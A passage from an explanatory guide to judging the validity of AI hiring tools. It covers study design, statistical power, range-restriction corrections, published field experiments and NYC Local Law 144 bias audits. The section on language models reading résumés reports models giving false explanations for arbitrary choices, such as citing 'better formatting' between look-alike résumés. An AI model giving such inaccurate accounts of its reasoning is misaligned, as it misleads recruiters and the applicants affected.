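A vendor can then truthfully report that its scores agree closely with recruiters' choices. Suppose the scores correlate 0.8 with the recruiters' judgments, and those judgments correlate 0.2 with performance. If the scores are related to performance only through those judgments, their correlation with performance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.75, so close agreement with recruiters is very weak evidence of validity.

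A model trained on recruiters' past judgments might do better than the recruiters because it applies their preferences more consistently. But if they marked down people with gaps in their employment, the model will probably do the same, and its agreement with them will look like accuracy.

A buyer can often tell from the sample size that a validation study used an outcome other than job performance. Rejected applicants have no performance record at the company, so a study that includes them must have used another outcome, usually the hiring decision itself. Outcome labels such as "shortlisted", "advanced" and "recruiter match" are other signs.

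### Predictive and concurrent designs

ACT (2017) explains that the two standard designs differ in how much time passes between testing people and measuring their job performance, and in whether those people already work for the employer.

In a predictive study, the call centre scores all 2,000 applicants, hides the scores from everyone involved in hiring, and selects 200 people the way it always has. Six months or a year later, it compares their scores with their performance. The people in the study are real applicants who want the job, and the scores can't influence who gets it or how supervisors treat them. But the employer pays for the software for a year without using it to hire. If managers won't wait, the employer can let the tool screen applicants but send a random sample of low scorers on to the next stage, so that some are hired and can be compared with the rest.

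A concurrent study takes weeks. Current employees record the interview, supervisors rate their job performance, and the employer correlates the tool's scores with those ratings. But employees have little reason to polish their answers, and they may answer well because of what they learned on the job. The worst agents may also have left, so the study may miss the people the tool is supposed to identify.

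An employer testing software that reads résumés may be able to avoid the wait by scoring the stored applications of everyone it hired two or three years ago, including those who have left. As in a predictive study, the applications predate the performance, but here the outcomes are already on file. This method requires that the vendor did not train the model on the same people.

The Uniform Guidelines treat the time between collecting the scores and measuring the outcome as essential information. If a vendor's report gives only one date, or calls its participants "employees" throughout, the study was probably concurrent. That doesn't disqualify it, but the vendor should not claim that the scores predicted how applicants turned out.

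### How many people the study needs

A small study can easily miss a real correlation. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the true correlation is as large as they suppose. The approximate number of people required at the two-sided 5 percent level is

*n* = (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3

where artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is a function in any spreadsheet. The table compares these numbers with the benefit of hiring by score. It assumes that half of all applicants are suitable, that the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, and that scores and performance follow a bell curve.

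| True correlation | People needed in the study | Good hires out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 0.1 | 783 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 84 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the call centre would gain about 14 good agents a year among its 200 hires, which might well pay for the software. But it would need almost four years of hires to have a good chance of detecting the correlation, so an employer can benefit from a weak tool without being able to show that it works. A single disappointing study of 50 people doesn't prove a tool useless either, because a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than four times in ten.

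The benefit is smaller for a less selective employer. One that hires the top half of its applicants takes many people with middling scores.

Very large studies have the opposite problem, because even a tiny correlation can be statistically significant. Talent Select AI cited a study of 66,000 people to SHRM. In a study of that size, a correlation of 0.008 would be statistically significant but worthless for hiring. Employers need to know the size of the correlation to judge a tool, so a vendor that reports only significance hasn't given them enough information.

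### Reading the result

A correlation from a sample is an estimate, and a 95 percent confidence interval shows how imprecise it is. To calculate one, the researcher applies artanh to *r*, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converts both results back with tanh.

Suppose a vendor's case study reports a correlation of 0.25 among 50 people. Artanh of 0.25 is 0.255, and 1.96/√47 is 0.286, so the ends of the 95% confidence interval are −0.031 and 0.541 on the transformed scale. Converted back to correlations, they are about −0.03 and 0.49, so the tool might be excellent or do nothing. With 200 people, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.12 to 0.38, and the buyer could be fairly confident that the scores predicted something.

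Vendors also tend to publish case studies of their successes. If a vendor ran ten studies of 50 people each on a tool with no validity, the best of the ten would show a correlation of about 0.22 on average. A buyer should therefore ask for the results of every study the vendor has run on the product.

For a single study, the Uniform Guidelines recommend cross-validation, which means testing the model on people outside its training sample. A vendor's report should give the sizes of the training sample and the test sample. If it gives only one number, the vendor may have used the same people for both.

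### When only those hired have outcomes

If the employer used the tool to help reject applicants, the low scorers are missing from the study and the remaining scores are closer together. Differences unrelated to the score then account for a larger share of the variation in performance, so the correlation between score and performance falls. Psychologists call this range restriction.

The standard correction uses *U*, the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired:

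*r*<sub>applicants</sub> = *U* × *r*<sub>hires</sub> / √(1 + *r*<sub>hires</sub>² × (*U*² − 1))

Suppose the correlation among hires is 0.15 and applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as hires' scores (*U* = 1.5). The top of the fraction is 0.225, the bottom is about 1.014, and the corrected correlation is about 0.22. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, rejecting slightly more than a third of applicants on the score alone would give a *U* of about 1.5. The formula assumes that the score was the only basis for selection and that the same straight-line relationship holds for hired and rejected applicants.

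Researchers often also correct for unreliable performance ratings by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the original correlation of 0.15 becomes 0.21, and the correction for range restriction then raises it to 0.31. Each step may be justified, but a vendor that reports only the 0.31 has doubled its result through corrections alone. Neither correction makes the evidence stronger, because if the original interval includes zero, so does the corrected one. Buyers should look for the words "corrected" or "operational" and ask for the original correlation, which the Uniform Guidelines classify as essential.

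### The dispute over correction

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that meta-analyses in their field, which combine many studies of a selection method, had corrected validity estimates far too much for decades. They admitted that they had used and taught the same methods. Few studies report how widely applicants' scores were spread, so researchers took *U* from those that did and applied it to all of them. Those values came from predictive studies, in which the employer may have used the test to hire people, but about 80 percent of all the studies were concurrent.

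In a concurrent study, the employer chose its staff by another method, such as an interview, before anyone took the new test. That selection narrows the range of scores on the new test only to the extent that the two methods are correlated. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the correlation is 0.5 or less and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, the correction will generally be under 10 percent. With a *U* of 1.11, 0.15 becomes 0.17 instead of 0.22.

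Sackett and colleagues cite a European meta-analysis of ability tests that had values of *U*, which compares the spread of employees' and applicants' scores, for only 20 of its 120 studies. Corrections for range restriction and unreliable ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, though 78 percent of the studies had used current employees. In another analysis, of a US government aptitude test, the researcher assumed that employees' scores were only 0.67 times as spread out as applicants'. In a later set of 264 comparable studies, the figure was 0.94. After revising such corrections, Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates for most of the highly ranked selection methods by 0.10 to 0.20.

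Critics replied that the revision went too far the other way. In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) objected that Sackett's team had not used real-world data to find out how much range restriction concurrent studies had. The objection has some merit, because an employer that retests its staff with a tool similar to the one used to hire them will get a narrow range of scores, whatever the design is called. Sackett's team had allowed for such cases but thought them uncommon. *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, the team's reply to another group of critics, stressed that they supported correction whenever researchers had the necessary information.

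*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) describes two studies, of 2,942 and 2,880 people, that used the same assessment and outcome with existing customers of financial institutions and with new applicants. The correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups, and correcting the figures for existing customers would probably have overestimated the tool's validity among applicants. Because the participants were consumers rather than workers, this is only indirect evidence about hiring. In *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection*, Le, Oh and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction method that estimates how far selection has narrowed the range of performance ratings, and tested it in simulations.

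An employer with its own data can avoid most of this argument. Hiring software usually scores every applicant, so the employer can calculate both standard deviations instead of borrowing them. It should not guess *U* from its hiring rate. Sackett and colleagues describe 174 US colleges that offered places to 62 percent of applicants on average. If the colleges had based those offers only on scores from the SAT admissions test, *U* would have been 1.54, but it was 1.2. Some vendors have taken the warning seriously, including SHL, whose *Guidance for the interpretation of validity coefficients* tells clients that common corrections can produce overestimates.

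### Checking groups separately

A tool can predict performance overall and still be inaccurate for one group. Suppose men at the call centre average 60 on the interview score and women average 50, but both solve the same share of problems on the first call. The scores underestimate the women, so the employer would turn some of them away in favour of men who do no better. The Uniform Guidelines use the term "unfairness" for a gap in scores that is not matched by a gap in job performance.

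To look for biased prediction, the researcher fits one line that predicts performance from the score for everybody, then checks whether one group's actual performance is consistently above or below that line. The correlation may also differ between groups, but small numbers make this hard to establish. If only 30 of the agents belong to an ethnic minority and their correlation is 0.3, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.07 to 0.60. The guidelines accept that small employers generally can't do such studies, and place the duty mainly on large employers and test developers.

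A vendor with many clients is therefore in the best position to do this work. If its report gives pass rates by group but no performance data by group, the vendor has not done it.

### Writing it down

The study's report should allow a stranger to check the result. Among the items that the Uniform Guidelines mark as essential are:

- the dates of the scoring and of the performance measurement
- the method of job analysis and the tasks it identified
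- a full description of each outcome, with rating forms and instructions
- how the researchers chose the sample, and its makeup by race, sex and ethnic group
- every relationship they investigated, including the ones that came to nothing
- any corrections, alongside the uncorrected correlations
- how the employer will use the score, and why
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions.

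A validation study can easily overlook how the employer will use the score. Evidence that people above a pass mark do better than people below it may not justify ranking those who passed, and recruiters who see a ranked list will tend to start at the top.

The guidelines also rule out some substitutes for evidence of validity, including promotional literature, testimonials, a test's general reputation and figures on how many employers use it.

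### What a small employer can do

A firm that hires ten people a year would need more than eight years to reach the 85 people in the table, but it can look for other evidence.

If the assessment is a sample of the work, the firm can rely on content evidence. An applicant who reconciles invoices in the assessment is doing part of a bookkeeper's job, and the firm can document the match in a few days by comparing the exercise with a job analysis. But the Uniform Guidelines don't accept content evidence for traits such as intelligence, personality, judgment or leadership, or for skills that employees will learn after they start. So a firm can't use content evidence to validate software that infers conscientiousness from a video, even if the interview questions are about bookkeeping.

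Small firms can also pool their hires. Nine dental practices that each hire ten receptionists have 90 people in total, enough to detect a correlation of 0.3. The practices need to use the same version of the tool and the same rating form. They should first compare people within each practice, because one dentist may rate everybody more harshly than another. A trade association or the vendor could organise this, and the guidelines encourage such cooperation.

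A firm can also use a validation study done elsewhere. Under the guidelines, the study must clearly demonstrate validity, and job analyses at both workplaces must show that people do substantially the same major tasks. The study should also include evidence on fairness to the groups in the firm's labour market. The firm therefore still has to analyse the job in its own workplace, which a vendor is unlikely to mention when it offers one study as proof for every customer.

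If none of this is possible, a small firm can give every applicant a work-sample test instead. For 40 people, that may take less effort than validating software.

### Repeating the check after purchase

Dave Schmidt of DCI Consulting told an audience of HR professionals that validation is "not a one-and-done", SHRM reported in July 2026. He called the vendor's study a foundation that an employer has to build on with data from its own jobs. The Uniform Guidelines set no expiry date for validation studies, but mention changes in the job and the labour market as reasons a study may become outdated.

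When the vendor changes its model, the employer can have the new version score stored applications or recordings from people whose performance is already known, then recalculate the correlation between scores and performance. This may take a day instead of a year. The employer should insist on the recalculation even if the new scores look much like the old ones. If the old scores correlated at 0.3 with performance and 0.95 with the new scores, the new scores' correlation with performance could in principle be as low as zero.

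An employer can't rely on old records when the applicants or the job change. Once many applicants use a chatbot to prepare their interview answers, a fluent answer may no longer distinguish a good agent from a poor one, and only people hired since then can show whether the scores still work. The employer also needs new outcome data if it moves the simple calls to an automated system and leaves agents with the difficult ones.

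ERE advises recruiters to follow a tool's performance over years, not months, and small yearly samples are a good reason to do so. Suppose the call centre has performance data for 170 of its 200 hires each year. A fall in the correlation from 0.30 one year to 0.20 the next could easily be due to chance. Only a fall to below about 0.1 would be statistically significant. The employer should therefore add each year's hires to the same file and analyse several years together, with separate analyses for people scored by different versions of the model.

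## What studies of AI hiring tools have found

Suppose the call centre's validation study finds a correlation of 0.25 between interview scores and job performance. Psychologists have measured for decades how well older selection methods predict job performance, so the managers can judge the result against the methods they could have used instead.

### How well the older methods predict performance

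In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of the evidence on hiring methods, which has since been cited more than 6,500 times. Work samples, ability tests and structured interviews ranked highest, all with correlations above 0.5. In 2022 Sackett and colleagues revised the statistical corrections behind these estimates, which lowered most of them, though the revision is disputed. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the two sets of estimates side by side, as corrected correlations with overall job performance.

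| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questions, weighted by what predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
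| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The same method works better in some workplaces than in others, so the last column gives a range for its validity. In about nine out of ten workplaces, validity should be above the low end of that range.

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers in an agreed way, while in an unstructured one the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. If half of all applicants are suitable and an employer hires the top-scoring tenth, a correlation of 0.42 between scores and job performance gives about 79 good hires out of 100. A correlation of 0.19 gives about 63, and hiring at random gives 50.

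The estimated correlation between ability test scores and job performance has fallen again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts it at 0.22 in studies from this century. Suggested reasons are that manufacturing jobs dominated the older data and that employers now count teamwork and helpfulness, which ability tests predict less well, as part of good performance.

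Some of the best selection methods are impractical for initial screening. Employers can't test trainee applicants on job knowledge they haven't learned yet, or hold structured interviews with 10,000 people. The alternatives to an AI résumé filter at this stage are therefore ability tests, biographical questions and a recruiter's quick skim. The filter can be worth using even if it is less effective than a structured interview, as long as the interview still follows.

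The list contains no AI tools. When readers asked how games, recorded video interviews and automatic essay scoring compared with the older methods, Sackett and colleagues replied that they also wanted to know and hoped enough evidence would soon accumulate.

### A favourable review

Michael Campion of Purdue University's business school thinks there is now enough evidence to conclude that machine-learning tools can meet the two basic requirements of job-relatedness and reliable scoring. His paper, *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (2025), draws on nearly 20 studies from leading journals, the earliest from 2016. He also concludes that most organisations should at least consider some uses of these tools.

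The studies cover several kinds of tool:

- For written applications, software predicted recruiters' ratings about as well as a highly trained person did. In another study, scores based on schoolteachers' work histories predicted their performance and whether they left.
- For written or spoken answers to assessment exercises, scores predicted supervisors' ratings of managers and technical professionals. Among warehouse workers, they predicted performance and turnover together.
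- For recorded interviews, scores predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance employees.
- For personality, software that analysed people's words produced scores that correlated with their answers to personality questionnaires. These studies did not examine job performance.

Most of this is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns real jobs and employers care about supervisors' ratings and turnover. Campion also reports that none of the studies found that machine learning widened the gaps in pass rates between groups.

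He says the predictions are about as good as those from ability tests, whose validity he puts at 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. The second figure comes from a 2007 source, which predates the 2022 revision. Correcting 0.20 only for unreliable performance ratings, with the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues generally used, gives about 0.26. That would place the AI tools above unstructured interviews and well below structured ones. Validity at that level is useful in software that can score thousands of people in an afternoon.

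Campion writes in his article that a model trained on biased data will reflect the bias, which is more accurate than his claim that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity and bias. He also counts agreement with human raters as evidence in the tools' favour, although it is weak evidence of validity.

He received no specific funding for the review, but he has a professional stake in its subject. Two of the 13 studies he lists as examples are his own, and one of those is the only study he found in which machine learning both improved prediction and reduced gaps between groups. His involvement is a reason to wait for another team to repeat the result, but not a reason to disbelieve it. Vendors' employees may have written some of the other studies. A buyer can check the authors' employers, which journals usually print on the first page.

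The review is much less favourable to software that matches applicants to job descriptions, one of the most common products. Campion found "almost no objective, independent research" in his field on how well it works, although many makers of applicant-tracking systems sell it. He says that companies rarely run validation studies of these tools, and that most vendors advise clients to use the scores only to decide whose application to read first. He also does not recommend having untrained staff score applicants with a general-purpose language model.

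### A résumé screener that overruled recruiters

Unlike a correlation, an experiment can show whether an employer hires better people because it used the tool. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes one of the few such experiments, at a large company hiring software engineers in one location.

The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications it had received over four years. The algorithm used education, past employers, listed skills and the other words in a résumé to predict who would receive a job offer. In the experiment, it identified new applicants whose predicted chance of an offer was above 10 percent. The company interviewed a random selection of them regardless of its recruiters' opinions, and the recruiters decided about the rest as usual. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

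Applicants whom the algorithm chose but the recruiters would have rejected were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than applicants whom both would have chosen. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many had no referral, had no previous job, or had a degree from a less prestigious college.

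This is surprising, because one might expect a model trained on a company's past decisions to copy its recruiters' prejudices. Cowgill attributes the result to the recruiters' inconsistency. For example, if they usually rejected graduates of little-known colleges but occasionally let a few through, and those few did well in the interviews, the model could learn that such graduates were worth interviewing. If the recruiters had rejected all of them, the model would have had no successes to learn from. It also helped that the model predicted who would pass the interviews, not whom the recruiters would choose to interview.

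A simple linear formula with a few variables could reproduce 70 to 90 percent of the productivity gain from the algorithm, although Cowgill thinks finding the right formula might have been impossible without building the larger model first.

The experiment is strong evidence that this algorithm improved hiring at this company. But the company wanted as many qualified engineers as it could find, so applicants did not compete for a fixed number of places. The experiment did not test how well the algorithm chooses among qualified applicants, which an employer with only 100 places would need it to do.

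Li, Raymond and Bergman studied how an algorithm can learn about kinds of applicants that an employer has seldom hired. One way is to interview some of them partly to learn more about the group, which computer scientists call exploration. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study used past applications to simulate whom different résumé-screening algorithms would have sent to interview, and that the algorithms' choices had more hiring potential than the recruiters' actual choices. Because this was a simulation, it shows less than Cowgill's experiment about what happens when a company acts on the recommendations.

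### An AI voice that conducted interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report the randomised experiment mentioned earlier, in which 70,000 applicants got a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions and also looked at standardised test results. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the applicants were seeking entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The agent, Anna AI, belonged to PSG Global Solutions, the recruitment firm that took part.

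With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12 percent, job starts by 18 percent and 30-day retention by 17 percent, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse.

The abstract reports these increases "among all applicants". If 18 percent more applicants started work and 17 percent more were still there after 30 days, then new employees stayed at almost the same rate in both groups. The AI interviews filled more jobs without any visible loss of quality, but the people hired were no more likely to stay. Filling more jobs is still a large benefit for a firm that struggles to fill vacancies.

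eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review those interviews as interviews with a human. Applicants don't seem to have minded the software much, since nearly four in five of those with a choice picked it.

### A commercial interview scorer

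People scored the answers to Anna AI's questions, whereas Avery and colleagues tested software that scores answers itself. In 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to record answers to five standard questions on a platform that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used. The platform's AI scored the 1,019 completed interviews from transcripts, without using faces or voices. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. Four professional recruiters scored the same interviews against the same criteria.

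A year later, the researchers found about 80 percent of the applicants on LinkedIn. They checked who had a new job or role, which of the unemployed had found work, and who held a senior position. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting these outcomes as the recruiters' scores or an AI score of the résumé.

Part of the reason may be that the recruiters made familiar mistakes. Their scores varied with the time of day. They tended to score an applicant's later answers similarly to the first. They also gave so many applicants nearly the same score that the cut-offs for their top 10 percent and top 25 percent were the same.

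This evidence is valuable because independent academics collected it and it concerns a product on sale. Its serious limitation is that getting a job is different from doing it well. Other employers decided who got those new jobs, probably after interviews, and people who interview well will tend to impress both the software and the next employer. Seniority is also a weak test, because people who already held senior posts when they applied would usually still hold them a year later. An employer would want the same comparison with performance ratings.

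The experiment also found that many applicants dropped out when asked to interview, especially if the interview was recorded, an effect that would not show up in a correlation. In a control group that only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent of applicants continued. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68 percent continued, but only 40 percent of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. Well-qualified applicants dropped out too. Among those with a college degree, 87 percent continued in the control group and 41 percent completed the recorded interview.

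The recorded format seems to have caused most of this loss. Telling applicants that AI would score their answers lowered completion by only about 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer that buys such a product could get more accurate scores and still hire weaker staff if the best applicants never record an interview.

### Language models that read résumés

In the test by Castleman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger of two résumés in 96 percent of pairs on average, but accuracy depended heavily on how far apart the two applicants' qualifications were. The table shows how often nine models chose the stronger résumé when it had one or three more of the relevant qualifications than the other. Two language models wrote the test résumés, so most cells give a range. The last column comes from a smaller check with real résumés that software engineers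 posted on Reddit.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Real résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 90% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 70% |
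| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 43% |

The low figures come mostly from models declining to pick either applicant, which counted as an error, rather than picking the weaker one. For most models, these refusals made up more than 80 percent of errors. Claude Sonnet 4 made an error in about 4 percent of all pairs, but only 7 percent of those errors were wrong choices, so it preferred the weaker applicant in roughly three pairs out of 1,000. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the exception, because most of its errors were wrong choices.

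But many hiring products have to rank every applicant, so they put one above another even when the two are close. Castleman and colleagues suspect that close cases are common in competitive hiring, where a firm may receive many similar applications.

The study also included pairs of equally qualified applicants, for which the right answer was to choose neither. Most models picked someone in more than 10 percent of these pairs when the résumés contained clues to race or gender. Some of the models' explanations for their choices were false. For example, a model might acknowledge that the two applicants were equally qualified and then choose one for "better formatting", although the résumés looked alike. A recruiter who reads such an explanation could easily mistake an arbitrary choice for a reasoned one.

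When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they selected White men least often. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes another large experiment, in which leading models also favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Both studies found that rankings can depend on more than qualifications, but the group that lost out differed, so an employer can't predict the direction of the bias without testing its own model on its own vacancies.

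All nine models in the Princeton study date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared. Larger and newer models generally did better in the study, so current models would probably score higher on the same pairs. Castleman and colleagues have published their code, so an employer can use its own job descriptions to test whichever model its vendor now uses.

### Résumés written by AI

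Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, which raises the question of whether AI screeners prefer AI-written text. Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were not consistently better at judging résumés they had written themselves. All the models tended to do slightly worse on Claude's résumés than on Gemini's, and for GPT-4o mini the gap reached 16 percentage points.

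This doesn't settle the question, because the same model wrote both résumés in each pair, so the screeners never chose between a chatbot's wording and an applicant's own.

Campion says that, in his experience, applicants who submit AI-generated answers tend to be weaker and don't score well enough to be hired, because the answers are generic. His experience was with highly skilled jobs that had few openings. For less skilled jobs, he thinks a chatbot's answer may be good enough to pass and may hide a serious weakness, such as poor command of the language. If so, the same scoring software could work well for hiring engineers but badly for hiring shop assistants.

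### What recruiters do with a recommendation

Vendors often say that their software only makes recommendations and that a human decides. This protects applicants only if the human would notice a bad recommendation. When the company Cowgill studied told its recruiters what the algorithm had recommended, they chose to defer to it. That was sensible in their case, because the algorithm judged candidates better than they did. When Cowgill statistically combined the two judgments to predict interview results, the recruiters' opinions added almost nothing to the prediction.

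In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people assessed applicants for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI that favoured applicants of certain races. The biased recommendations made the participants' judgments less independent. The participants had no career or company reputation at stake, so professional recruiters might be more careful, though the recruiters in Cowgill's study also deferred to the recommendations they were given.

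AI scores can also influence evaluators for the better. In an earlier field experiment, Avery and co-authors found that evaluators rated women lower than men, and that the gap closed when the evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores.

People in these studies moved toward the software's assessment, whether it was good or bad. A human reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for validity evidence. An employer that wants an independent opinion can have the recruiter record a judgment before seeing the score.

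### Does a good result apply to the product on sale?

A vendor can cite any of the favourable studies in its sales material. Suppose two companies sell software that scores interview transcripts with a language model. The first trained its software on performance ratings of call-centre agents and tested it on new agents. The second trained its software on recruiters' past choices and did not test it. Both can truthfully say that published research supports using machine learning to score interviews, but a buyer can learn hardly anything about the second product from that research.

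The validity of older methods also varies between settings. Structured interviews have the highest average validity in Sackett and colleagues' list, at 0.42, but the middle 80 percent of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. Some of this variation comes from how well people design and run the method. Assessment centres, for instance, predict performance better when both psychologists and managers do the assessing. An employer that asks every candidate the same five carelessly written questions is using a structured interview, but it shouldn't expect to reach the average validity.

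AI products probably vary at least as much, because they can differ in their training data, the outcome they predict and the information they receive. Cowgill's algorithm was trained on hundreds of thousands of applications to one company, and the data showed which applicants had passed that company's interviews. A vendor could copy the method exactly and get a much worse result for a client with only 300 old résumés. Campion says that some studies found a minimum of 500 cases and that accurate measurement takes many thousands. The quality of the past decisions also matters. If a recruiter skimmed 100 applications to find five people to interview, 95 of the model's 100 training examples are rejections that nobody considered carefully.

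Campion expects a generic product to predict less well than a model built for the employer, though he thinks a small organisation may reasonably accept this to save money. He also says buyers should evaluate a generic product's accuracy rather than assume it. Sackett and colleagues' findings also suggest that tailored methods predict better, since employers design most of the methods at the top of their list for a particular job.

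A buyer who knows which language model a hiring tool uses can't assume the tool will perform as that model did in a study. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant uses models from OpenAI, among others, but LinkedIn decides what the model sees and what instructions it receives, and can change either, so GPT-5's results in the Princeton study are not results for Hiring Assistant. In that study, rewording the instructions typically moved the results by about 4 percentage points. Changing the occupation could move them more. Gemma 3 12B chose the stronger résumé in 96 percent of pairs for software engineers but 84 percent for nurses.

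A study is more useful to a buyer the more closely it matches the planned use. The buyer should compare the product version, the job, the applicants, the outcome and what the employer will do with the score. A US technology company considering the platform that Avery and colleagues tested has a good reason to try it, and mainly needs to add data on job performance. A German hospital that wants to use the same platform to reject applicants for nursing jobs would need its own study, because the country, language, occupation and consequence of a low score would all be different.

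## Bias audits and what they leave out

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish a yearly bias audit of the software they use to assess applicants. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the city's Local Law 144 the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The auditor compares how often a tool favours applicants of each sex and ethnic group. Nobody has to compare the scores with job performance, so an employer can comply without any validity evidence.

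### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, lists three conditions. The software must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must help an employer decide whom to hire or promote, including by early screening. It must also substantially assist or replace human discretion. A program that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The law covers only jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time and fully remote jobs attached to one.

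Whether New York City's AI hiring law applies often depends on the words "substantially assist". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that they cover an employer that relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a mark that combines the software's score with a recruiter's rating. The law applies if the software's score makes up 60 percent of the mark but generally doesn't if it makes up half, even though the software and the applicants are the same.

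An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have audited the tool within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its careers pages or link to one. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown.
- The employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, at least ten business days beforehand. A general notice on the careers pages is enough.

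The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation, such as one for a disability. Applicants who don't qualify for an accommodation have no right to a different assessment, so they can be sure of avoiding the software only by not applying.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation at the top rate for a year would come to $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant, so employers can't easily work out what breaking it would cost.

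Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer can keep using a tool whatever the results, though the employer must still obey anti-discrimination laws.

### Impact ratios

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the impact ratio calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the men's, 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

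Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Forty women would just meet that threshold, while 39 would give a ratio of 0.78. The four-fifths rule is only a guideline, and Local Law 144 doesn't mention it, but most readers of an audit will look for 0.8.

The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, comparing each group with the one that did best. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, because a ratio based on a handful of people means little. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, but it would rise to 1.0 if one more woman advanced.

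Many tools score people instead of passing or failing them. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the data and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio compares those shares.

### Random scores produce good ratios

Software that gave every applicant a random number would do well in a bias audit, despite having no validity. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, one group's rate would almost never be less than four-fifths of the other's. With 100 of each, it would fall below that threshold by chance about 12 times in 100.

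A reasoning test that picks good workers could easily do worse in a bias audit than a product that scores applicants at random, with an impact ratio of 0.7 for one group. An employer that compared the two products only by their audits would buy the one that gives random scores.

At least one published audit came close to this thought experiment. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audit's applicant scores were made up using Python's random-number function, so its ratios had no clear connection to how the product treated real people.

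### Scoring above the median and being chosen

An employer with 2,000 applicants rarely interviews all 1,000 who score above the median. If it invites only the top 200, the impact ratio for invitations can be very different from the one in the audit. The table shows two invented tools, each used on 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
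| Tool A, top 200 | 150 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Tool B, above the median | 540 | 460 | 0.85 |
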